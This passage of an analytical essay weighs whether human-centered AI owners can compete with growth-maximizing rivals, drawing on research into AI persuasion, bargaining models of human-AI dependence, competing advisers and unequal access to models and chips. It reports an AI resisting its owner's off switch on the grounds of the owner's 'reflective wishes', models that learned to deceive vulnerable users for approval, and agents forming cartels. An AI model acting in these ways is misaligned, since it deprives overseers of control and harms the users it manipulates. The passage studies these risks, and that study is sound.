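In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety had independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its main findings. UNESCO has since recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In its March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to define "red lines".

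Some scientists may not have given up the goal. The two scientists in Think Global Health knew of nobody still pursuing it in 2025, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) that some laboratories had said they aimed to build a mirror cell. Scientists also disagree about which preliminary research to forbid. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules for possible medical uses, considers a broad moratorium premature.

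There is still time to settle this. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create such organisms in ten to 30 years.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. An owner gains nothing by copying a rival that develops mirror life, because a second mirror organism would not protect anyone from the first. Giving up mirror bacteria also sacrifices little. Mirror molecules may make useful drugs, but chemists can produce them without the bacteria. The restraint of 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence that people would also give up something profitable.

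### Goals that need living people

A growth maximizer's goal doesn't depend on anyone's survival. If a plague killed a human owner, an obedient AI could keep accumulating resources as the owner had wanted. An AI told to do what a group of people want has a harder task, because the people may not yet know what they want and have to stay alive and able to think until they work it out. If they die first, the AI may hold a lot of flexible influence with nobody left to decide how to use it.

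Christiano listed this weakness among the exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption. His most drastic answer was to store people and revive them after the danger had passed, though he doubted this would be necessary.

Storing people would make them much easier to protect. If each person took up one cubic meter, all 8 billion would fit in a cube two kilometers on each side. But nobody knows how to revive a stored person, and stored owners could not notice or correct their AI's mistakes. An AI could instead keep a detailed record of what people wanted and act on it after their deaths. That might satisfy an owner who cared only about carrying out those wishes, but not one who wanted the people to live.

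### Industries that serve machines

The AI researcher Andrew Critch worries about a slower danger that requires neither a plague nor a hostile AI. He distinguishes industries that need living human customers, such as farming, medicine and education, from industries that serve machines. If a mine supplies a robot factory, which supplies a chip plant, which supplies the computers that run the mine, all three could in principle continue without human customers.

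Once machines can do all the work in the second group, its companies can grow by selling to one another. They then compete with people for land, water and energy. Suppose a hectare earns $1,000 a year as a wheat field and would earn $10,000 under solar panels that power a data center. A landowner who wants the highest return will choose the panels. As panels replace more fields, food prices rise, and people who have lost their wages to automation can't outbid the data centers.

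Air quality could deteriorate in a similar way. The owner of a factory without human workers or customers has no commercial reason to keep the surrounding air breathable. Laws could require it, but a government that depends on taxes from such factories may hesitate to enforce them. These harms could occur even if every AI does what its owner asked and no owner wants anyone to starve or choke.

Critch has responded by working on AI for health care, so that industries that depend on human survival also grow. The process he describes might not have time to finish, because technology powerful enough to run an economy without people might first allow someone to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident. It is also unclear how industries that serve people could keep up unless governments protected them permanently.

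### What people cost to keep

An average person needs about 100 watts of food energy, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. Feeding 8 billion people therefore takes about 0.8 terawatts of food energy. The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, so food energy equals about 4% of that.

A growth maximizer has no reason to help keep humans alive, so human-centered owners may have to do it alone. The table shows how much of their energy they would need to feed everyone.

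| World energy use | Food energy as a share of the total | Share of their energy if human-centered owners hold half | Share of their energy if they hold a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts (today) | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 200 terawatts | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 2,000 terawatts | 0.04% | 0.08% | 0.4% |

If energy use grew by 3% a year, each tenfold increase would take about 78 years. Feeding a fixed number of people takes a fixed amount of energy each year, like the fixed yearly sum in the comparison with Norway's oil fund, so the owner doesn't fall further behind forever. The early years could still be very hard for owners who start with a tenth of the world's energy.

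Food is only the minimum that people need. Americans use nearly 10 kilowatts each for everything from heating to transport. Providing 10 kilowatts for each of 8 billion people would take 80 terawatts, four times what the world uses now. If people's standard of living kept rising with the economy, the share of it that goes to them would not fall.

Human needs look far larger when we count the land used to produce food. Farms and pastures cover about a third of Earth's land and provide, on average, less than 0.02 watts of food energy per square meter, counting only the food people eat. A solar farm might average 10 watts per square meter, so covering all this land with panels would supply around 480 terawatts, or 600 times the energy in the food.

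A growth maximizer confined to Earth would thus have a strong motive to take farmland. The motive would weaken if growth moved into space, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. An owner who could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the farms alone. The danger to people may therefore be greatest when machines can replace them but most industry is still on Earth.

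### Why protection may cost more than upkeep

The resources needed to feed people depend mainly on how many people there are, but the resources needed to protect them also depend on what a rival or an accident might do to them. Suppose a disease made outdoor farming impossible and people had to grow crops indoors under electric lamps. If 1% of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding 8 billion people would take 80 terawatts. People would also need clean air and sealed buildings. More efficient ways to make food would reduce the electricity needed, but they would have to be ready before the crops failed.

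A rival could spend much less than this, because it needs only one method of attack that works, while the defender has to protect people, livestock and crops against all of them. This difference in cost would also make such hazards useful for extortion.

Protecting a few people takes far fewer resources. Under the same assumptions, indoor farms for 10,000 people would need 100 megawatts, the output of a small power station. An owner who cared only about the survival of humanity could build several such shelters, but one who cared about everyone now alive would have to put most of its effort into prevention. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues likewise treat countermeasures against mirror life as a limited fallback, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeded.

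### What machines cost to keep

Machines have weaknesses that people don't. The most advanced chips come from a small number of plants, mostly in Taiwan, and those plants rely on equipment that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A data center also stops working soon after it loses power and runs out of backup fuel. A few people could survive the collapse of the electrical grid by growing their own food, though 8 billion could not.

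A growth maximizer's dependence on chips and electricity gives human-centered owners only a limited advantage, because their own AI needs them just as much. Human-centered owners also have to keep humans alive, which is a weakness their rival doesn't have.

Human-centered owners gain more from the fact that machines still need people to build and repair them. If a plague killed the technicians at chip plants and power stations, the growth maximizer's computers would eventually fail too. For now, even an owner who cares nothing for people has reason to keep many of them alive, including these technicians and the farmers who feed them.

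### When machines no longer need people

Two papers from November 2026 model what happens when that need ends. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. If the AI is an obedient tool, the second party is whoever controls it, so a growth maximizer with an obedient AI corresponds to the model's AI that cares nothing for humans.

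Suppose that people need 10% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and that this share is also enough to keep them working. If the AI would lose 30% of its output without them, both sides can gain from a deal, because the AI produces 90% of its maximum after giving them this share and 70% without them. If it would lose only 5%, it does better without them, because it produces 95% of its maximum instead of 90%.

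These percentages depend on how much the AI relies on people, and making it ten times as capable changes none of them. Even when a deal is possible, an AI with enough bargaining power may pay people only enough to keep them working, which could be less than they had before.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. In the second case, if they could destroy 7% of the AI's maximum output, working alone would leave it with 88%, and paying them would again be worthwhile. But if the AI became ten times as productive and people could do no more damage than before, the loss would shrink to 0.7%, too little to make paying them worthwhile.

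Once the AI needs nothing from people and they can't hurt it, only care for them will make it give up resources that it could use. Mohseni calculates the minimum weight, α, that the AI must place on human welfare rather than on its own goal:

α ≥ κx/(κx + b).

Here κ is the AI's capability, x is the share people need, and b, the model's value for human welfare before AI, is about 0.63. If x is 10%, the minimum is 61% when κ is 10, 94% when κ is 100 and 99.4% when κ is 1,000. The exact percentages depend on how the model measures the two goals. The minimum approaches 100% only if the AI's use for extra resources grows without limit compared with people's. If the AI made people's resources more productive at the same rate, the minimum would stop rising.

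Mohseni points out that an AI that doesn't need people could make them worse off without a war by outbidding them for land, energy and materials, much as Critch fears. Most American horses and mules disappeared in a similar way after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If the AI instead left people alone, Mohseni agrees that they would lose nothing.

The other paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), examines which kinds of AI would become more common over time as AI systems compete. AIs that share software or computers may all fail together. If people give priority to repairing the AIs that have helped them, then helping people works like insurance against these failures.

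For example, suppose a selfish group of AIs grows by 20% in a normal year and a helpful group by 10%. Every tenth year, instead of growing, both groups are disabled by a shared failure. People restore 80% of the helpful group but only 10% of the selfish one. After ten years, the helpful group is 1.9 times its original size and the selfish one has shrunk to about half. If the selfish AIs could restore 80% of their group themselves, it would be 4.1 times its original size and would have outgrown the helpful group.

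People also have to tell helpful AIs from selfish ones, which takes effort. Everyone benefits if AIs become more helpful, so each person is tempted to leave the checking to others. Even when helpful behavior survives, there may be too little of it to prevent human decline.

Lo and Zhao assume that selfish AI activity harms people, and that the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. As long as AIs can't repair themselves, a shrinking human population also weakens the AIs, which in the model keeps them from driving humanity to extinction. Once AIs can repair themselves, extinction becomes possible.

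Neither model predicts when machines will stop needing people. Mohseni assumes that the AI's independence and bargaining power increase with its capability, and notes that new tasks for humans might keep appearing. The models also don't rule out that enough owners will pay to keep people alive out of concern for them.

Mohseni recommends tracking how far AI still relies on human labor, chips and power, and making binding agreements about AI's future conduct while people can still halt its development. For instance, a growth maximizer would be more likely to agree to reserve farmland for food while it still needed human technicians. But someone would have to enforce that agreement after the technicians were no longer needed, possibly against an AI that could outthink the enforcers.

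## Persuasion trials and the owner as the weak point

Even if owners are kept alive, their wishes can change. A rival that can change what the owner of an obedient AI wants doesn't need to defeat the AI or harm anyone.

Christiano's list of exceptions includes two separate problems with persuasion. One is that a rival might manipulate an owner into selling a company, trusting a hostile adviser or giving up a goal. If both owners are people, each can try the same tricks on the other.

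Christiano thought it mattered more that some values might be easier to argue people into than others. Suppose there are 100 human-centered owners and 100 growth maximizers, all equally rich and all using the same AI to win converts. Each year, 2% of the human-centered owners become growth maximizers, but only 1% of the growth maximizers become human-centered. After 50 years, about 37% of the owners would be human-centered, and that share would eventually settle at a third. The human-centered owners couldn't recover by copying their rivals' methods, because they would already be using them. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case, since the same action has different results depending on which values the AI promotes.

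### Trials of AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. Each model tried to persuade the participant of an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of people who did not have a persuasive conversation. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

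In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report that before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 people talked with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar election trials in Canada and Poland the next year. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

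The American conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by two or three points out of 100. The shift is small, but *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. In Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by ten points or more. People may have had weaker views about the measure than about Trump.

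In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and with 19 professional canvassers. The best performers could win £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the issues and were paid to research them. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

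Canvassers from the same firm then competed with AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity the firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. After each conversation, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average gift by 7 pence and AI by 21.

| Trial | People | Immediate effect of AI | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
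| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues: US presidential election | 2,306 | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: British policy issues | 2,782 who answered again later | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: gifts to charity | 2,888 | 21 pence of £1 | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

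### Facts, targeting and larger models

AI seems to persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. In the 2026 experiments, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited AI to the speed and length of the debaters' replies, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. In the Canadian election trial, AI raised the share of people intending to vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it had to avoid them.

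The models' claims were often inaccurate. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of them as accurate, but the most persuasive settings produced more errors. When told to concentrate on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lin and colleagues had told their models to stick to facts, but the models supporting right-wing candidates still made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

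The AI's persuasiveness doesn't seem to come from its errors. When the 2025 team told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. But people are bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

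Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points in the 2025 experiments, even when the model knew the person's age, politics and reasons for their view. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages about controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In both studies, the AI was trying to persuade strangers it knew fairly little about. A rival trying to manipulate one very rich owner could study years of that person's letters and decisions, and might gain much more from tailoring the argument.

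Larger models persuade better, but size matters less than later training. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rival may therefore be able to build a persuasive AI without access to the largest models.

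### From political opinions to lasting goals

None of these experiments tried to change what a person ultimately cares about. Someone who hears that a housing policy would lower rents may support it because they already wanted lower rents. The information changes only their belief about how to reach that goal. Few facts could show that human welfare doesn't matter, so it may be much harder for an AI that relies on facts to talk an owner out of caring about people.

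It is also reassuring that AI's effect faded. Less than a sixth of it remained after five to ten months, so an owner who had one dangerous conversation would probably return most of the way to their earlier views.

A determined rival would talk to the owner repeatedly. Suppose each conversation shifts an owner by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later. If shifts add up, the total shift from monthly conversations would be 14 points after the second one and would level off at about 17. More frequent conversations might push the owner further, or the owner might get bored and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

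Some decisions also can't be undone after the persuasion wears off. People in the charity experiment showed no lasting change in their willingness to give, but Save the Children kept the money. Similarly, an owner only has to stay persuaded long enough to sign a contract. Christiano was particularly worried that people would give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

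Averages can also hide this danger, because a shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved by 100 points. Among people in the 2026 experiments who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Many of those who switched may have needed only a small shift to cross the middle of the scale. But a rival who can approach a thousand owners needs to find only the few who are easily persuaded.

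The election trials offer a little evidence on whether persuasion is easier in some cases than in others. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate after talking with that candidate's AI than after talking with the opponent's.

| Election | Candidate further to the left | Candidate further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris: 3.1 points | Trump: 2.2 points |
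| Canada | Carney: 8.4 points | Poilievre: 9.8 points |
| Poland | Trzaskowski: 9.5 points | Nawrocki: 6.3 points |

Neither side had a consistent advantage, and the differences were within the margin of error. This counts against the idea that AI can persuade people to support one side in ordinary politics much more easily than the other. But it's weak evidence about a contest between caring for people and valuing growth for its own sake, because all six candidates promised to improve people's lives.

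### Obedience as a handicap

Dai's objection that an obedient AI may inherit its owner's mistakes applies even if no rival manipulates the owner.

One mistake an owner can make is failing to see what is valuable, such as a technology that takes twenty years to develop or a good reputation in a distant market. If the AI leaves long-term planning to its owner, it will ignore both, while a rival AI that plans freely will acquire them. The problem is worse if the AI acts only on plans its owner can understand, because it then has to reject good plans that are too complicated for a person to follow.

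Christiano replied that the AI should serve what its owner would want on reflection. If every other AI were buying a mineral the owner had never heard of, the owner would presumably agree, after thinking about it, that their own AI should buy some too. The AI can therefore match its rivals' purchases without waiting for its owner to understand the reason.

On reflection, an owner would want to know what is going on and stay in control, among other things. But an owner surrounded by far more capable machines may not be able to tell whether they are in control, so Christiano applied the same test of reflection to these wishes. The AI has to preserve the control that the owner would recognize as real if they understood the situation.

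Readers trying to interpret Christiano distinguished understanding a plan from evaluating it. A chief executive may be unable to check an engineer's calculations but can ask three other engineers to look for errors. Similarly, an owner might use other AIs to score a plan that no human could follow in full. That would remove the limit set by human understanding, provided the other AIs were trustworthy.

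Christiano's answer would also help against manipulation. If a rival persuades an owner to order the AI to give away a company, the AI can assess whether the owner would have agreed after hearing the other side and thinking for a month. If not, carrying out the order would not serve the owner.

It is hard to say what the AI should do when the actual owner disagrees. Dai gave the example of an off switch. Researchers had originally called an AI "corrigible" if, among other things, it at least tolerated people's attempts to switch it off. An AI that serves its owner's reflective wishes might conclude that the owner would really want it to keep running, and resist. The AI might be right, but the owner would struggle to tell its resistance from a rebellion.

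Christiano expected such conflicts to be rare if the AI understood its owner well, and thought an AI with good judgment would be right on average when it overruled the owner. He also said designers might want to make AI always accept correction as a precaution, even if that sometimes went against what the owner would prefer on reflection. Dai answered that the AI might learn the wrong way to reflect. It would then be confidently mistaken about what its owner wanted and give little weight to the owner's protests.

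A clever rival could exploit an AI whether or not it always follows its owner's latest wishes. If it does, anyone who can manipulate the owner can control the AI. If it can overrule those wishes, the owner's power depends on how it tells manipulation from an honest change of mind. Suppose that after a year of conversations, an owner decides that animals matter as much as people. The owner may have learned something or may have been manipulated, and a transcript of the conversations might not show which.

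As a compromise, the AI could obey any order to stop but delay orders that can't be reversed. An owner can undo a mistaken shutdown by switching the AI back on, but may never recover a company they gave away. A rival could still get ahead by persuading an owner to switch off their AI for a few years.

### Limiting contact

An owner could follow Christiano's suggestion of isolation and talk only to a small, controlled group. The owner would probably hate living this way, and would find it harder to make allies, hear criticism or persuade anyone.

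The 2026 experiments suggest a milder rule, under which an owner would accept only short, infrequent outside messages. Limiting AI to human speed and message length reduced its persuasive effect by about 4 points, from roughly 14 to 10. But the owner would also learn less, since people who talked with the slower AI rated how much they had learned about 12 points lower.

Because the effects of persuasion fade, an owner could also set a waiting period before any irreversible decision and hear nothing more from the other side during that time. Six months would probably remove most of the effect of a single conversation. But a growth maximizer that decided at once would win any deal that couldn't wait that long.

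### AI advisers that check arguments

An owner could instead have an AI read every argument first. AI is already fairly good at checking facts. In the 2025 experiments, an AI's accuracy ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers.

An adviser would have to point out which facts the other side had left out, as well as remove false claims, because accurate claims persuade people about as well as inaccurate ones do. At the most persuasive settings in the 2025 experiments, about 70% of the claims were accurate, so removing the false ones would leave most of the argument in place.

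*Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes training AI advisers to protect people from deception by AI. One AI would practice deceiving people, another would work out how the deception succeeded, and a detector AI would learn to warn people in time. An owner who used this method would need to keep updating the detector as rivals' methods improved. The training would also create a skilled deceiver, which the owner would have to keep away from everyone else.

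Warnings about a source can help people resist persuasion even without any analysis of its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a trial in which ChatGPT spent three rounds trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. Such warnings take little effort, but a rival could also use them to discredit an owner's honest adviser. In the trial, ChatGPT was defending the view of most economists, so people who distrusted it were more likely to keep their misconceptions.

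The adviser may also manipulate the owner. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes models that learned from users' approval. Some learned to deceive and manipulate the most vulnerable users to get a thumbs-up, while behaving normally with everyone else. An owner who tested such an adviser on ordinary people might find nothing wrong with it.

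### Several competing advisers

An owner who can't find one trustworthy adviser might still get good advice from several untrustworthy ones. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proved that a user who consults several AIs can sometimes get advice almost as good as a perfectly aligned AI would give, even if all of their aims differ somewhat from the user's.

The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's own. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to AI number i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that, for every action and state,

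|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε.

In one version of the model, the user compares the AIs and then relies on whichever serves her best. If no provider can gain by changing its AI's behavior while the others keep theirs the same, she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. She doesn't need to know the weights, as long as suitable ones exist.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each company's AI values the patient's health plus an extra 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes that company's drug. If the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, the average of the AIs' aims is the patient's health plus a constant 0.1, so the biases cancel out and ε is 0.

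If both AIs give poor advice, either company could win the doctor by offering perfectly honest advice instead. Honest advice improves patients' health and, because the biases cancel, also raises the average of the two companies' payoffs. At least one company must therefore gain by making the offer, so the poor advice can't last.

Competition doesn't remove a bias that all the advisers share. If some patients need no drug at all, both companies would still rather sell them one. The average of their aims then includes a bonus of 0.1 for prescribing anything, which makes ε 0.05, and the doctor could lose up to 0.1. An owner might have the same trouble if every AI developer profited from customers who kept expanding. All the advisers would favor growth, so switching between them would not help.

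To test the condition, the researchers created 100 AIs by rewording a single set of instructions, then measured how well the AIs' judgments matched a target. The best weighted mixture of the AIs had about half the error of the best single AI for ethical judgments, and more than 70% less error for film ratings. A simple average did much worse, so an owner who consults many AIs needs to weight their answers rather than average them equally.

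The guarantee also assumes that the user can tell which adviser serves her best and that the providers don't cooperate against her. AI agents in the vending machine tests formed cartels, so advisers could plausibly cooperate too.

In the model, advisers can influence the user's beliefs but not her aims. This is the largest gap for an owner worried about manipulation. Competition might protect an owner from bad investment advice but not from an adviser who slowly persuades the owner to care about different things.

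### Rivals that nobody can persuade

A human owner who only maximizes growth can also be manipulated. Someone might talk them into a bad investment, or into caring about other people. They need advisers and waiting periods as much as a human-centered owner does, and their obedient AI has the same trouble deciding when to question an order.

If the rival is instead an AI with a fixed, written goal and no owner to consult, people might still mislead it about the facts, but no argument would change its goal. A human growth maximizer could create such an AI by writing "own as much as possible" and giving up the power to revise it. The owner would lose little by doing this, because the goal is simple and they don't expect to want to change it later.

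A human-centered owner could also write down a goal and make it permanent, but that would make today's mistakes about what is good for people permanent too. An owner who wants to be able to correct those mistakes has to remain open to argument, including from rivals.

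## Unequal access to the best models and chips

To copy a rival's strategy, an owner needs tools about as good as the rival's. Even with the same wealth and the same plan, an owner will fall behind if its AI is weaker or it has fewer chips to run the AI on.

### A market with strong and weak agents

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a week-long market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. In short interviews, 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated with the others in a workplace chat program without consulting its owner. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers then met to hand over the goods.

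Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody learned who had which model until after a survey.

People represented by Opus made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so having the weaker agent cost a person roughly a fifth of the price of a typical item. Opus sold one broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

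The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The sample was small and unusual. The volunteers all worked for an AI company and traded cheap items with colleagues, and only 52 of them finished the survey. Opus may also have sought out better opportunities, which would exaggerate its effect on prices.

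Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. Owners therefore lost nothing measurable by being kind to colleagues, but those with weaker models lost money.

The weakest models may be at the greatest disadvantage. In the bargaining experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the least capable group of models accepted loss-making contracts 22.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and 0% for the best models. An owner with a fairly good model might avoid loss-making deals but still pay a little more than its rivals.

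*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: giving everyone a basic agent, and issuing credentials so that agents can choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. It warns that a solution is unlikely to come easily. An owner who avoids stronger agents gives up some profitable trades, and an owner who doesn't notice losses to stronger agents has no reason to seek either remedy.

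### Who may use the best models

Anyone could pay to use Opus 4.5, but in 2026 some owners could not get the best models at any price. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at exploiting software flaws, so that they could secure their systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organizations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

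The US government then began to decide who could use new models. A June executive order called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). The same month, the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic. Anthropic had to withdraw both models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

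Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision as arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 two weeks later, at first only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted.

These restrictions gave some owners a head start over others, regardless of their values. A foreign charity lost access to Fable 5 just as a foreign growth maximizer did. The developer has the longest head start, because it can use a model before anyone else knows the model exists.

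### Who has the chips

Computing power is distributed very unequally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

AI companies can use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A human-centered owner of AI could do the same, but the company that owns the chips might raise the price, prefer another customer, or stop renting to it on a government's orders.

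The gap between individual sites is even larger. One of China's largest AI data centers, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its cost at $6.4 billion. Smuggling makes the national comparison uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's total.

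A follower can't close such a gap quickly, even with plenty of money. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of construction to full operation. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

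### How long a lead in models lasts

Leads in models have been much shorter. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight model with the first public proprietary model to match its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

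Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at 4.4 months, measured by how long a task a model can complete. At the rate the leading models are improving, a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the trailing models can.

The lag is longer in hacking. In the summer, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, which the company had announced only five months earlier.

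These figures understate the developers' own lead. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Running a downloaded model also takes chips, so an owner who is three months behind in models but has 7% of a rival's computing power can run far fewer copies.

A lead of a few months can still have lasting effects. Defenders used their time with Mythos Preview to find flaws in systems before attackers had similar tools. An attacker with the same head start could have broken into those systems and stolen things that defenders could not recover with any later model.

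### When a lead grows

Suppose two owners grow at a continuous rate of 30% a year and one starts a year earlier. The leader will always be e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as large as the follower, so the follower keeps about 43% of their combined total.

The result changes if growth accelerates. An owner might use its output to pay for more AI workers, which produce better technology and more output to pay for still more workers. A simple formula for this is x′ = x², where x is the owner's size and x′ is how much it adds per year. An owner of size 0.1 grows at 10% a year, and an owner of size 1 grows at 100%.

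If the leader's size after t years is 1/(10 − t) and the follower's is 1/(11 − t), the follower stays exactly one year behind, but its relative position gets much worse:

| Year (t) | Leader | Follower | Leader's size divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

A shorter lag only delays the divergence. A follower three months behind would face a ratio of 1.25 in year 9 and 3.5 in year 9.9. To keep the ratio at 1.1, the follower would have to cut its lag to about five weeks by year 9 and to less than four days by year 9.9. Today's lag of several months would matter far more if growth became very fast.

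Accelerating growth also magnifies the effect of small sacrifices an owner makes for its values. Suppose two owners both start at 0.1, and one gives up 1% of its growth for other purposes. If growth were steady at 30%, its rival would be only 3% larger after 9.9 years. Under the accelerating formula, the rival would be twice as large. But a human-centered owner who started a year ahead could give up to one eleventh of its growth, about 9%, and never fall behind.

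The formula gives an infinite size at 10 years, so it must stop applying before then. If neither owner could grow beyond size 10, the leader would reach that limit at 9.9 years and the follower at 10.9, and they would then be equal again. The leader's advantage would be permanent only if the leader had used the year in between to take something the follower could not get later.

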